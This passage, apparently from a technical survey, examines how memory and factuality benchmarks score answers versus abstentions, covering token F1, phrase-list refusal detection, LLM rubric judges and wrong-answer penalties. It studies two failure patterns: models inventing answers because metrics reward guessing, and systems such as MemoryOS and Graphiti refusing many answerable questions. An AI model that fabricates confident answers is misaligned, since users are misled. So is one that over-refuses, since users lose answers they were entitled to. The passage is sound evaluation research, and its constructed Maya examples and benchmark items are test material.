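Real gold answers look like this too. LongMemEval, the memory benchmark that *RecMem* also used, includes questions with a false premise, and their gold answers explain what is missing. In one item from the published responses of Hindsight, a memory system, the user asks how many engineers they lead in their new role as Software Engineer Manager. The gold answer is that the information is not enough, because the user mentioned a role as Senior Software Engineer but not as manager. Hindsight replied that the user leads "a team of 5 engineers" as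 a Senior Software Engineer, without pointing out that the question was about a different role. The benchmark's grading marked the reply as wrong, but the reply's token F1 would be 12/32, or 0.38, while "I don't know" would get 0.

In another item, the user asks what they baked for their uncle's birthday party, but the messages mention only a niece's party. Hindsight replied that it had no record of baking for the uncle, then described the lemon blueberry cake for the niece. This reply was graded correct and is arguably the most helpful one possible. Its F1 would be 24/67 (0.36), partly because describing the cake makes the reply long. The invented reply "You baked a lemon blueberry cake for your uncle's birthday party" would score higher, at 12/28 (0.43).

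### Why a guess beats a refusal

On answerable questions, overlap metrics give a model no reason to abstain. Let c be the chance that its guess is right, R the score of the guess if it is right, and W its score if it is wrong. Then:

expected score of guessing = c × R + (1 − c) × W

None of these terms can be negative. "I don't know" shares no words with an ordinary gold answer, so it scores 0, and guessing never scores lower. Guessing usually scores much higher, because a full-sentence reply that repeats the question scores 0.71 against the gold sentence for Maya's answerable question with the wrong date, and 1 with the right one. If a model's date has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected score for guessing is therefore 0.72.

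A refusal can also repeat the question. "I don't know when Maya moved to Lisbon" shares four tokens with the answerable gold sentence and scores 8/15, or 0.53. Deleting "I don't know when" raises the score to 8/11, or 0.73, although the remaining words don't answer the question. The words that signal a refusal rarely occur in the gold answer to an answerable question, so they only lower precision.

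Unanswerable questions can change this calculation, depending on the gold format. Let u be the model's estimate of the chance that Maya's question is unanswerable. If the benchmark stores an empty string and the model abstains by returning one, abstaining has an expected score of u and guessing has an expected score of 0.72 × (1 − u), so abstaining is better when u is above about 42%. If the benchmark stores the refusal sentence instead, "I don't know" scores 0 whether or not the question is answerable, so it never scores higher than guessing, even when u is 100%.

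The longer refusal "There is no mention of when Maya moved to Lisbon" scores higher because it repeats the question. It scores 0.63 if the date is missing and 0.47 if it is given, while the guess scores 0.50 and 0.72 respectively. The model must still assign a probability of about 65% to the question being unanswerable before this refusal has a higher expected score than the guess. Subtracting marks for wrong answers would lower these thresholds, but plain overlap scores don't do this.

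### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

Memory papers usually report results on only the 1,540 answerable LoCoMo questions. The full release has 1,986, and the other 446 are adversarial, meaning that the conversation does not contain the answer. The *LoCoMo* documentation for EvalScope, a program that runs the benchmark, shows an item with separate "answer" and "adversarial_answer" fields. The second field holds a trap answer, if there is one. Researchers have scored these 446 questions in at least five ways.

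One way to score refusals is to check for a set phrase. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) scores a response 1 if it contains "no information available" and 0 otherwise. *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) describes the same rule.

The "answer" field for adversarial questions is mostly blank, which causes problems for programs that expect a gold answer. In *ATANT v1.1*, Tanguturi (2026) counted 444 adversarial questions with an empty gold answer and two with a yes-or-no negation. Tanguturi also examined a script from the code of Mem0, a widely used memory system. Its matching function returns "false" whenever the gold answer is empty, so a correct refusal and an invented answer both fail. Tanguturi, who develops a competing benchmark, says this inverts the intended reward, but strictly speaking it removes the reward, since every response to these 444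 questions gets the same score.

The opposite bug, which marks every response correct, is just as easy to write. In most programming languages, every string contains the empty string, so when the gold answer is empty, any response passes a test of whether it contains the gold answer. *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* reports that this bug gave AutoMem, another memory system, 100% on the adversarial questions. Its developers then added an optional GPT-4o judge, which accepted 427 of the 446 responses, or 95.74%. The bug inflated AutoMem's score only slightly because the system apparently did well on these questions, but it would also have given 100% to a system that invented every answer.

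If the program doesn't check for empty strings, the two-way substring match in *Learning to Remember* would also mark empty responses to answerable questions as correct, because an empty string is contained in every gold answer.

Many researchers leave out the category of unanswerable questions. *Mem0* (2025) excluded it because ground-truth answers were unavailable, although the paper also says that systems should recognise these questions as unanswerable, which would have been enough to grade them. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) calls the exclusion the standard evaluation protocol. *MemForest* (2026) found the same exclusion in two public scoring programs and noted that the public judge prompt assumes a non-empty reference answer. It therefore reports the 446 questions separately, using the same strict prompt about answerability for every system.

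| Treatment of the adversarial questions | Where it occurs | Refusal in free wording | Invented answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response must contain "no information available" | *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* | 0 without the phrase | 0 without the phrase |
| Empty gold answer fails every response | script examined by Tanguturi | 0 | 0 |
| Empty gold answer matches every response | AutoMem, before the fix | 1 | 1 |
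| LLM judge | AutoMem, after the fix | 1 if the judge recognises it | 0 if the judge notices |
| Left out | *Mem0* | not scored | not scored |

Leaving out the unanswerable, or adversarial, questions can change which system looks best. *Route to Remember* (2026) used an LLM judge on all five LoCoMo categories. A memory stored in the model's weights scored 46.9% overall and one stored as text scored 46.4%, and both failed on the adversarial questions. A version that verified its answers and regenerated them when needed scored 73.1% on those questions and 60.4% overall, the highest score. Most of that lead would disappear in a comparison limited to answerable questions. In *MemForest*, the paper's own system had no consistent advantage on the adversarial questions, and a rival, MemoryOS, did best with all three models tested.

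### Detecting refusals with a list of phrases

A phrase list is cheap, repeatable and easy to inspect, but it misreads responses in both directions.

Paraphrases are the most obvious problem. Hindsight's reply about the uncle's party begins "I do not have a record", so LoCoMo's phrase test would fail it. Small changes in wording can also change the result. "There is no information available" passes, but "No information is available" fails because "is" splits the phrase "no information available".

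A response can also hedge and then answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation where a user asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes, without giving any quantities. The model first lists what "we need to know", then assumes that Steve wants ten plants and concludes that he needs ten vines. A scorer that treats "we need to know" as a refusal phrase would count this as an abstention, even though the model gave the user an invented number.

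A reply also passes LoCoMo's phrase test when the disclaimer comes last, as in "Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019, but there is no information available to confirm it". So does "There is no information available about her job, but she moved in June 2019", where the refusal is about something the user didn't ask.

A longer list catches more paraphrases, but it also flags more real answers as refusals. If a user asks why Tom turned down a job, the correct answer might be "He said he did not have enough information about the salary", which a list containing "not have enough information" would classify as a refusal. A rule that cancels the credit whenever a refusal continues with specific facts would catch the invented number of vines, but it would also reject Hindsight's helpful remark about the niece's cake. To distinguish these cases, a scorer has to identify which question each part of the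 response answers.

A binary rule can't represent responses that fall between a refusal and an answer. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score LoCoMo responses from 0 to 3. On adversarial questions, a response gets 0 if it presents the trap answer as true, 1 if it is uncertain but doesn't clearly reject the premise, and a higher score if it recognises that the information may not be available.

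### Credit for refusing answerable questions

A scorer can also be too generous to refusals. In *Eywa*, a paper on a memory system, Joshi (2026) found that a LoCoMo-style F1 scorer can give credit for a refusal if the gold answer does not appear verbatim in the passages the memory system retrieved. This is presumably meant to avoid penalizing a model for abstaining when it wasn't given the answer.

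But a passage may support an answer without containing its exact words. For example, a message from April 2021 might contain "Maya landed in Lisbon last month". The model can infer that she moved in March 2021, even though the string "March 2021" doesn't appear. If it replies "I don't know", the scorer can reward it for refusing a question it should have answered.

Joshi's remedy is refusal-aware F1:

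refusal-aware F1 = 0 if the response is a refusal

refusal-aware F1 = token F1 otherwise

The formula as printed gives 0 to every refusal, including correct ones on adversarial questions. The accompanying text makes clear that Joshi means it for answerable questions only, so implementations should include that condition. With the condition added, the formula removes the mistaken credit and the 0.53 that "I don't know when Maya moved to Lisbon" gets for repeating the question.

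This metric leaves the other problems of overlap scoring in place. The formula depends on the program correctly identifying refusals, so using a phrase list introduces all the errors described above. If the program mistakes a correct answer for a refusal, that answer now gets 0 instead of its usual F1. Wrong answers still get credit for repeating words from the question, so a full sentence with the wrong date still gets 0.71. Tuning a model on this metric would encourage guessing even more, since refusals no longer earn any score. Joshi uses the metric only for diagnosis, reports judge accuracy as the main LoCoMo result, and recommends tracking refusal rates alongside accuracy.

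Refusal rates matter because a system can do well on unanswerable questions by refusing often. Kyrkewood compared ways of shortening long conversations. The crudest, truncation, kept the first session and the most recent text, up to 4,000 tokens. It had the lowest accuracy on answerable questions, 17.1%, compared with 46.8% for the best method. But it scored 72% to 86% on the adversarial questions, depending on the conversation. Including those questions raised its overall accuracy to 30.5%.

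Kyrkewood excluded the adversarial category from the main results on the grounds that it rewards removing content and conflates memory quality with response calibration. That is a good reason not to average adversarial questions with the others, but a weaker reason to drop the category. Reported separately, 17% on the other questions and over 70% on the adversarial ones accurately describe a system that has lost most of the conversation and usually declines to answer when it lacks the information.

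*REMem* (2026) has a better way to report both sides. It tells every system to write "no information available" when it can't answer, and counts either that phrase or a failure to produce any answer as a refusal. It then calculates precision, the share of refusals that were justified, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused, over the full benchmark. Its F1 combines these two figures and does not measure token overlap.

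| System | Refusals | Precision | Recall | F1 of refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REMem | 344 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Graphiti | 954 | 38.9% | 83.6% | 53.1% |

On the adversarial questions alone, Graphiti scores 83.6% and REMem 56.8%. But 61.1% of Graphiti's 954 refusals, about 583, were on answerable questions, which is more than a third of all the answerable questions in LoCoMo. REMem wrongly refused only about 92. A third system, Mem0, refused just 90 times in total, so it can't have correctly refused more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

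The fixed phrase makes these counts easy to reproduce, but they depend on how reliably each model follows the instruction to use it. A model that abstains in its own words would count as having answered. If empty outputs count as refusals, a system that crashes on an adversarial question is scored as having refused correctly.

### Training on a word and grading with a judge

Li and colleagues used string matching and an LLM judge for different purposes in the same study. They trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on maths and coding problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece over several turns. In some conversations, the researchers withheld pieces to make the problem unsolvable, and the model got a reward of 1 if its final response contained the word "Abstain" and 0 otherwise. String matching suits training because it is fast and deterministic,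 and the model can learn the required word.

In the final evaluation, GPT-4o judged whether each response indicated that the question was not yet solvable. According to the paper, exact matching would have been unfair to the other models, which had not been trained to write "Abstain" and might say the same thing in ordinary language. By GPT-4o's judgment, the paper's trained Qwen3-8B model abstained on 73.4% of the unsolvable problems, compared with 33.5% for GPT-4.1 and 35.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A search for the word "Abstain" would probably have put GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near zero and made the trained model's lead look about twice as big.

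The training results also illustrate the incentive to guess, though the reward was for correct answers rather than token overlap. When only accuracy was rewarded, the abstention rate of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. It rose to 68.4% when a tenth of the training conversations were unsolvable and rewarded abstention, and to 92.8% when half were, but in the latter case the model also learned to refuse solvable problems. Its accuracy on problems revealed in pieces, as a share of its accuracy when it saw the whole problem at once, was 71.9% with a tenth of the conversations unsolvable and 27.4% with half.

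To check the judge, Li and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 100 maths examples, half of them solvable. Agreement was 0.92 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 for the trained version. The trained model's answers should be easier to judge because it had learned to abstain with a fixed word, but the difference between eight disagreements and three could also be chance.

These figures support using a judge to recognise refusals in free wording, at least in maths. The researchers also used the judge on coding, database and action tasks, which the human check did not cover. They already knew which problems were unsolvable, so the judge only had to decide whether a response expressed an abstention, not whether an answer was correct or the evidence justified a refusal.

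## How a rubric judge grades correctness and abstention

An LLM judge reads the question, the gold answer and the response together, then labels the response using a written rubric. It can therefore recognise a refusal in any wording and ignore words that only repeat the question. How well it does this depends heavily on the rubric, and two judges that seem similar can give the same response opposite grades.

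### The parts of a judge

A rubric judge usually receives the question, the gold answer and the response. *MOSAIC* (Tsang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 923 questions about long conversations with text, images, audio and video, adds a list of accepted alternative answers and a flag for whether the question is answerable. With the flag, the judge would not have to guess that a refusal is correct, as it does when LoCoMo leaves the gold answer blank. A judge that checks attribution also needs the source text.

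The judge's grades also depend on how much of the response it is given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) normally gives its judge only the final answer. When the judge was also given the model's reasoning, it found more abstentions, but a smaller share of them were justified. The reasoning often contains expressions of doubt before a confident final answer.

The judge's output is text, so a program must convert it into a label. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, classifies each call as a verdict, a refusal by the judge, or a malformed output. Counting refusals as one more label would make a judge that refused everything look perfectly consistent, while dropping them would mean testing each judge on a different set of items. *JudgeSense* therefore repeats each comparison on the items that all the judges answered,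 and reports a stricter figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

Malformed judge outputs raise a similar problem. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude a response from the accuracy figure if the judge returns anything except "correct" or "incorrect". This is harmless if such outputs are rare and random, but it biases the result if they cluster on long or confusing responses. For their maths and science questions, they rewrote the prompt to reduce invalid outputs and told the judge to choose "incorrect" in unclear cases.

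### Choosing the labels

The simplest label set is binary. *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a model to manage an assistant's memory, uses a judge that returns CORRECT or WRONG. If the date of Maya's move is in the messages, "I don't know" and the incorrect date "June 2019" are both WRONG. A binary judge fixes the wording and length problems of token F1, but it creates no incentive to abstain on an answerable question.

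A third label for abstentions separates the two replies. It also lets readers decide afterwards how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

Graded scales give partial credit. Tsang and colleagues use five bands: 1.0 for a perfect match, 0.7 for a right answer with extra context or slightly imprecise wording, 0.5 for a partial answer, 0.3 for a wrong answer that "shows effort", and 0 for a completely wrong one. Refusing an answerable question also gets 0, so a wrong guess can score higher than admitting ignorance. MemoryOS, one of the memory systems they tested, refused so many answerable questions that it averaged only about 0.25 on them, less than a system would have scored by getting every answer wrong but plausibly enough for the 0.3 band.

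Graded scales are also harder to apply consistently. When two people independently scored 50 answers with this rubric, they chose the same band for only 60% of them.

A scale can also hide abstentions. The lowest grade in *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on personalising AI models, covers any response that "refuses or [is] off-base", so an honest refusal and a wrong prediction both get a 1. In practice, refusals averaged 1.27, because the judges sometimes gave a 2 or 3 to refusals that recited related facts. A separate abstention label would have kept these extra points out of the quality score.

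A checklist splits the grade into yes-or-no items. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses checklists for health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. Checklists suit long answers because the judge makes several small decisions instead of one large one. They take more work to write, and someone still has to add an item for abstention.

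Suppose the gold answer to Maya's question is just "March 2021", and a checklist has one item for the month and one for the year:

| Reply | Binary | Three labels | Five bands | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | correct | correct | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| 2021 | depends on the rubric | depends on the rubric | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| June 2019 | wrong | incorrect | 0.3 or 0 | 0 of 2 |
| I don't know | wrong | abstained | 0 | 0 of 2 |

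Only the three-label judge records that the last two replies differ in a way that could favour the honest one.

### The SimpleQA grader

Three-label judging became popular through SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Their grader is a prompted ChatGPT model that labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted:

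- A response is correct if it contains the gold answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- It is incorrect if it contradicts the gold answer, even with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I think".
- It is not attempted if it leaves out the gold answer without contradicting it.

By these rules, "March 2021, I think" is correct and "June 2019, I think" is incorrect. "2021" counts as not attempted, because it is true but too vague. The prompt also allows a response to omit parts of the gold answer that the question didn't ask for or already implies. "March 2021" therefore gets full credit when the gold answer is "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021", even though its token F1 was 0.44.

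Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two, which they call the F-score. If C is the share of questions answered correctly and A the share attempted, then:

F-score = 2C / (1 + A)

This F-score has the same form as token F1 and the same kind of break-even point. Attempting one more question raises the expected F-score when the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.40 should therefore guess whenever it is more than 20% sure. The labels distinguish abstentions from errors, but the F-score still encourages a lot of guessing.

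Later benchmarks have adapted the prompt and the scoring. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces the set to 1,000 cleaned-up questions and revises the grading prompt. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in 2025, adds a fourth label for partial answers. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it.

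### Two judges in sequence

AbstentionBench uses two judge prompts, one to decide whether a response is an abstention and the other to decide whether an answer is correct. Both run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are subjective, out of date or missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems and keeping only the final question. They also kept the original versions to test whether a model refuses too often.

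Under the abstention prompt, a response counts as abstaining if it corrects a false premise, answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question, or gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer when the answer changes over time. These are sensible responses, but including them makes the category much wider than "I don't know".

The prompt also includes the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues warn the judge that this label may be noisy, but it could still sway the judge in borderline cases. They make this worse by telling the judge to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers, neither of which shows how the model responded. They probably meant the model's answer rather than the reference answers. A safer design would withhold the label and have a program compare it with the judge's verdict afterwards.

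To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as full, partial or no abstention, and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They used half of the responses to refine the judge and the other half to test it:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
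| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Precision here is the share of responses flagged as abstentions that really were, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge flagged. With 150 test responses, the margin of error on accuracy is about five percentage points, so the three judges are effectively tied in accuracy, but they make different mistakes. The small model misses fewer abstentions but flags more ordinary answers by mistake. The researchers chose it because it was the cheapest. They had balanced the sample using an early judge's predictions, so the small model's accuracy on the full benchmark may differ from the 88% measured here.

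The benchmark then scores the tested model's own abstentions by precision and recall, as *REMem* does. Accuracy alone would miss drops in abstention recall. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 78% for the original, but its abstention recall was 46%, compared with 66%. The reasoning model s1.1 was five points more accurate than Qwen2.5 32B, the model it was built on, but its abstention recall was 28 points lower.

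Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models and datasets. But a model that always abstains would have perfect recall. Precision only partly reveals this problem, because it depends on the share of questions that call for abstention. In their version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every problem appears once with its background and once without, so a model that always abstained would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

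### Clauses for long answers and hedges

Judges can also be biased against short answers, whereas token F1 penalizes long ones. Early versions of the judge for *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), a benchmark of questions about group chats, consistently marked down correct answers for being terse. The final prompt includes the instruction that a concise correct answer "scores THE SAME as a verbose one". Owolabi also told the judge not to require supporting evidence on simple recall questions, since a short answer has no room for it.

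The MOSAIC rubric penalises length instead. If the gold answer is "a snowboard", the reply "A snowboard with multicolored graphic design" gets 0.7. The 20-word reply about Maya's childhood would likewise get 0.7, and "Sweden" would get 1.0. The penalty does limited harm in Tsang and colleagues' evaluation because they ask every system for the shortest possible answer, but it would lower the scores of ordinary chat replies.

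Rubrics differ most on replies that hedge and then answer. Under SimpleQA's rules, only the answer determines the label. Under AbstentionBench's, a reply that gives an answer can still count as an abstention if its caveat is clear enough. "June 2019, but I'm really not certain" is an error under SimpleQA and possibly an abstention under AbstentionBench. An invented date could therefore earn credit under AbstentionBench if Maya's question is unanswerable. If the question is answerable, "March 2021, but I'm really not certain" could count as over-abstention, even though the date is right.

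For a question with one factual answer, SimpleQA's rule is better because a user will probably remember the answer and forget the caveat. The broader definition is better for questions such as which team will win next year, where a guess with a clear warning can be the most useful reply.

A rubric also needs a rule for contradictions. SimpleQA doesn't accept answers that contradict the gold answer, so it rejects "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 or June 2019", which a substring match would accept. Under MOSAIC's rubric, a judge could reasonably give the same answer 0.5 for getting one part right or 0 for failing to answer.

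Partial credit works best when the rubric lists the parts of an answer that earn it. Some of Owolabi's questions ask how a person's preference changed, and the judge gives a third of a point each for the old preference, the new one and the reason for the change. When a question asks for the views of everyone in a group, the score is the share of members whose views the reply gets right. With a binary label, a reply that gets four of five people's views right would score zero, the same as one that gets nobody's views right. Owolabi also caps an answer's score at 0.3 if it attributes a fact to the wrong person.

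The remaining clause covers refusals. In *CMI-Mem*, "Not answerable" can be CORRECT only when the gold answer is also "Not answerable", in which case equivalent wording such as "cannot be determined" counts too. If the gold answer is specific, a refusal is WRONG, and Wang and colleagues warn the judge not to be misled by the reasoning that comes with it. The warning is useful because a refusal can give a careful, persuasive explanation of why information is missing when it is there. The same prompt has a lenient clause, inherited from LoCoMo evaluations, that accepts answers on the same topic as the gold answer and could undo some of this strictness.

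This rule works only if the gold field contains "Not answerable", so anyone using it on LoCoMo would first have to fill in the 444 blank fields. Owolabi's simpler rule always gives "NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION" a 0. That is reasonable in a benchmark where every question has an answer in the chat, but on LoCoMo's adversarial questions it would fail every correct refusal that used those words.

### Turning labels into a score

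Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is c, then:

expected score of answering = c − (1 − c) × L

The expected score for answering is above zero when c > L / (1 + L). With L = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, any chance of being correct is enough. With L = 1, the chance must be above 50%, and with L = 3, above 75%. If Maya's assistant has a 1% chance of guessing the date, the guess has an expected score of 0.72 under token F1 and −0.98 with L = 1.

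Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary accuracy scores are one reason models keep making things up. Developers tune their models to do well on tests that never reward abstaining, so the models learn to guess, like students who never leave an exam question blank. Of the ten popular evaluations the researchers examined, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's grading scale might put an honest refusal below an answer with factual errors, as the 0.3 band in MOSAIC does.

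They don't think more hallucination tests will fix this while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They propose adding a penalty for mistakes to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question's instructions. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. Without that instruction, the prompt doesn't specify how cautious the model should be, so the score partly measures whether the model's default caution happens to match the level the benchmark rewards.

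OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest follow from them:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy per answer given | 46% | 24% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.30 | 0.24 |
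| Mean score with L = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Mean score with L = 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5 thinking mini's, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 thinking mini does better on every other score in the table. With L = 1, both models score below 0, which is what a model that never answers would get. This means that both answered many questions they should have left alone, but not that either is useless, since SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard.

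Evidence from memory systems fits the argument about incentives. Ren and colleagues made refusal a separate question type in their benchmark. Two memory agents that left the underlying language model unchanged refused correctly on 68% and 77% of these questions, while five that trained it further did so on 9% to 23%. The researchers suggest that the training rewarded correct answers and successful retrieval but never refusal. One of the five, M2A, scored 23%, compared with 82% for its underlying model alone. M2A also changes how the model receives the conversation, so training may not explain the whole drop.

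Penalties also have drawbacks. The right L depends on the use, because a wrong film recommendation matters less than a wrong drug dose. A penalty also magnifies the judge's errors. With L = 3, marking a correct answer as wrong lowers its score by four points, compared with one point when there is no penalty. Publishing the counts of correct, wrong and abstained responses lets readers apply their own penalty.

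Benchmarks with unanswerable questions usually give a point for a justified abstention, which makes caution more attractive. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, and q the overall chance that the model's answer would be right. Abstaining has an expected score of u, so answering pays only when:

q > (L + u) / (1 + L)

With L = 1 and a 20% chance that the question is unanswerable, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. Even with L = 0, the model should abstain if the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be correct.

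### Coverage and paired refusal rates

Accuracy per answer is easy to inflate, since a model that answers one question correctly and skips the rest scores 100%. The figure therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. On a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, coverage should be calculated only over the answerable ones. Otherwise, correct refusals will lower it.

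Unanswerable questions need their own figure. Tsang and colleagues report a correct-refusal rate on 139 unanswerable questions next to a false-refusal rate on 784 answerable ones, specifically so that a system that always abstains can't look well calibrated. Such a system would have 100% on both. The table shows five of their twelve systems, with the last two columns derived from the published figures:

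| System | Mean score, answerable | Correct refusals | False refusals | Coverage | Mean score per answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, original media, MiMo | 0.73 | 41% | 2% | 98% | 0.75 |
| Simple retrieval, original media, MiMo | 0.61 | 73% | 14% | 86% | 0.72 |
| A-MEM, captions | 0.62 | 72% | 17% | 83% | 0.75 |
| Simple retrieval, captions | 0.39 | 84% | 43% | 57% | 0.69 |
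| MemoryOS, captions | 0.24 | 89% | 65% | 35% | 0.69 |
| Always abstains (hypothetical) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | none |

MemoryOS correctly refuses more often than the other four real systems, but its false-refusal rate shows that this is mostly because it refuses a lot overall. ReAct, which can search the conversation several times before answering, scores highest on answerable questions but also answers most of the unanswerable ones.

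Subtracting the false-refusal rate from the correct-refusal rate gives a rough measure of how well a system distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The result is 0 for a system that always abstains, 0.24 for MemoryOS, 0.39 for ReAct and 0.59 for simple retrieval over the original media.

The last column shows what the paired rates don't: each system's average score on the questions it answered. These averages are fairly close, from 0.69 to 0.75, so most of the gap on answerable questions comes from how often the systems refuse. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each system chose which questions to answer and a cautious one may have kept the easy ones. The fix in *JudgeSense*, comparing systems only on questions that all of them answered, would work here as well.

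Tsang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could partly predict from a question's wording whether it was unanswerable, scoring 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system could therefore correctly refuse some questions based on their wording, without detecting that evidence was missing.

Average accuracy can hide large differences in how systems handle refusal questions. With conversations of 32,000 tokens, two of the memory agents that Ren and colleagues tested had almost the same overall accuracy, 31.8% for Mem0 and 32.8% for MemAgent-7B. But on the refusal questions, a small sample of 22, Mem0 scored 77.3% (17 questions) and MemAgent-7B scored 13.6% (3 questions).

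### The Maya responses, graded again

The following rubric combines the clauses that worked best above:

1. Find the response's answer to the question asked. Ignore statements about anything else.
2. Choose ABSTAINED if the response says that it can't give the answer, and doesn't give one. Explanations and related facts are fine.
3. Choose CORRECT if the answer means the same as the gold answer. Length, format and hedges such as "I think" don't matter, and neither do extra details that don't contradict the gold answer.
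4. Choose INCORRECT for everything else. This includes conflicting answers, a wrong answer with a disclaimer, and a reply that neither answers nor abstains.
5. If the gold answer is NOT ANSWERABLE, never choose CORRECT. Any specific answer is INCORRECT.

A program then assigns the points. On answerable questions, CORRECT earns 1, ABSTAINED 0 and INCORRECT −1. On unanswerable questions, ABSTAINED earns 1 and INCORRECT −1. The table shows the earlier examples, graded by hand with this rubric. Token F1 uses the original gold sentences, including the full refusal sentence for the unanswerable question.

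| Response | Token F1 | Label | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When did Maya move to Lisbon? (March 2021)* | | | |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 | 1.00 | correct | 1 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 after leaving her job | 0.78 | correct | 1 |
| In March 2021 | 0.60 | correct | 1 |
| March 2021 | 0.44 | correct | 1 |
| March 2021, I think | 0.36 | correct | 1 |
| 2021-03 | 0 | correct | 1 |
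| Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 or June 2019 | 0.82 | incorrect | −1 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon | 0.73 | incorrect | −1 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 | 0.71 | incorrect | −1 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 after leaving her job | 0.56 | incorrect | −1 |
| Lisbon | 0.25 | incorrect | −1 |
| March 2019 | 0.22 | incorrect | −1 |
| June 2019 | 0 | incorrect | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | incorrect | −1 |
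| I don't know when Maya moved to Lisbon | 0.53 | abstained | 0 |
| There is no mention of when Maya moved to Lisbon | 0.47 | abstained | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | abstained | 0 |
| *When did Maya move to Lisbon? (not answerable)* | | | |
| There is no mention of when Maya moved to Lisbon | 0.63 | abstained | 1 |
| The conversation doesn't say when she moved | 0.40 | abstained | 1 |
| I don't know | 0 | abstained | 1 |
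| You never told me that | 0 | abstained | 1 |
| The conversation does mention when Maya moved to Lisbon: June 2019 | 0.84 | incorrect | −1 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 | 0.50 | incorrect | −1 |
| Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019, but there is no information available to confirm it | 0.32 | incorrect | −1 |
| There is no information available about her job, but she moved in June 2019 | 0.09 | incorrect | −1 |
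| *Which country did Maya grow up in? (Sweden)* | | | |
| Sweden | 1.00 | correct | 1 |
| According to what you told me last spring, your friend Maya grew up in Sweden before she moved to Lisbon | 0.10 | correct | 1 |
| *Who paid whom? (Maya paid Tom)* | | | |
| Tom paid Maya | 1.00 | incorrect | −1 |

On the answerable question about Lisbon, a pass mark of 0.5 on token F1 would accept three of the six correct replies and four of the eight incorrect ones. These examples were built to expose the metric's weaknesses, so it would be more accurate on real responses.

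Another rubric could assign some of these labels differently. SimpleQA's grader would probably label "Maya moved to Lisbon" not attempted, because it omits the date without contradicting it. This rubric labels it incorrect, because otherwise an evasive or broken reply would earn a point whenever a question was unanswerable, as empty outputs do in *REMem*.

This rubric doesn't penalize the phrase "After leaving her job", although the gold answer doesn't say why Maya moved and the model may have invented the reason. The judge would have to check the claim against the user's messages to find out.

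## How attribution is judged

Judging attribution means checking whether a source supports what a response claims, which can't be done with a gold answer alone. Overlap metrics don't use the source, and neither does a judge given only the question, the gold answer and the response. If a response includes a date, both methods score it the same whether the model found the date in a source message or guessed it.

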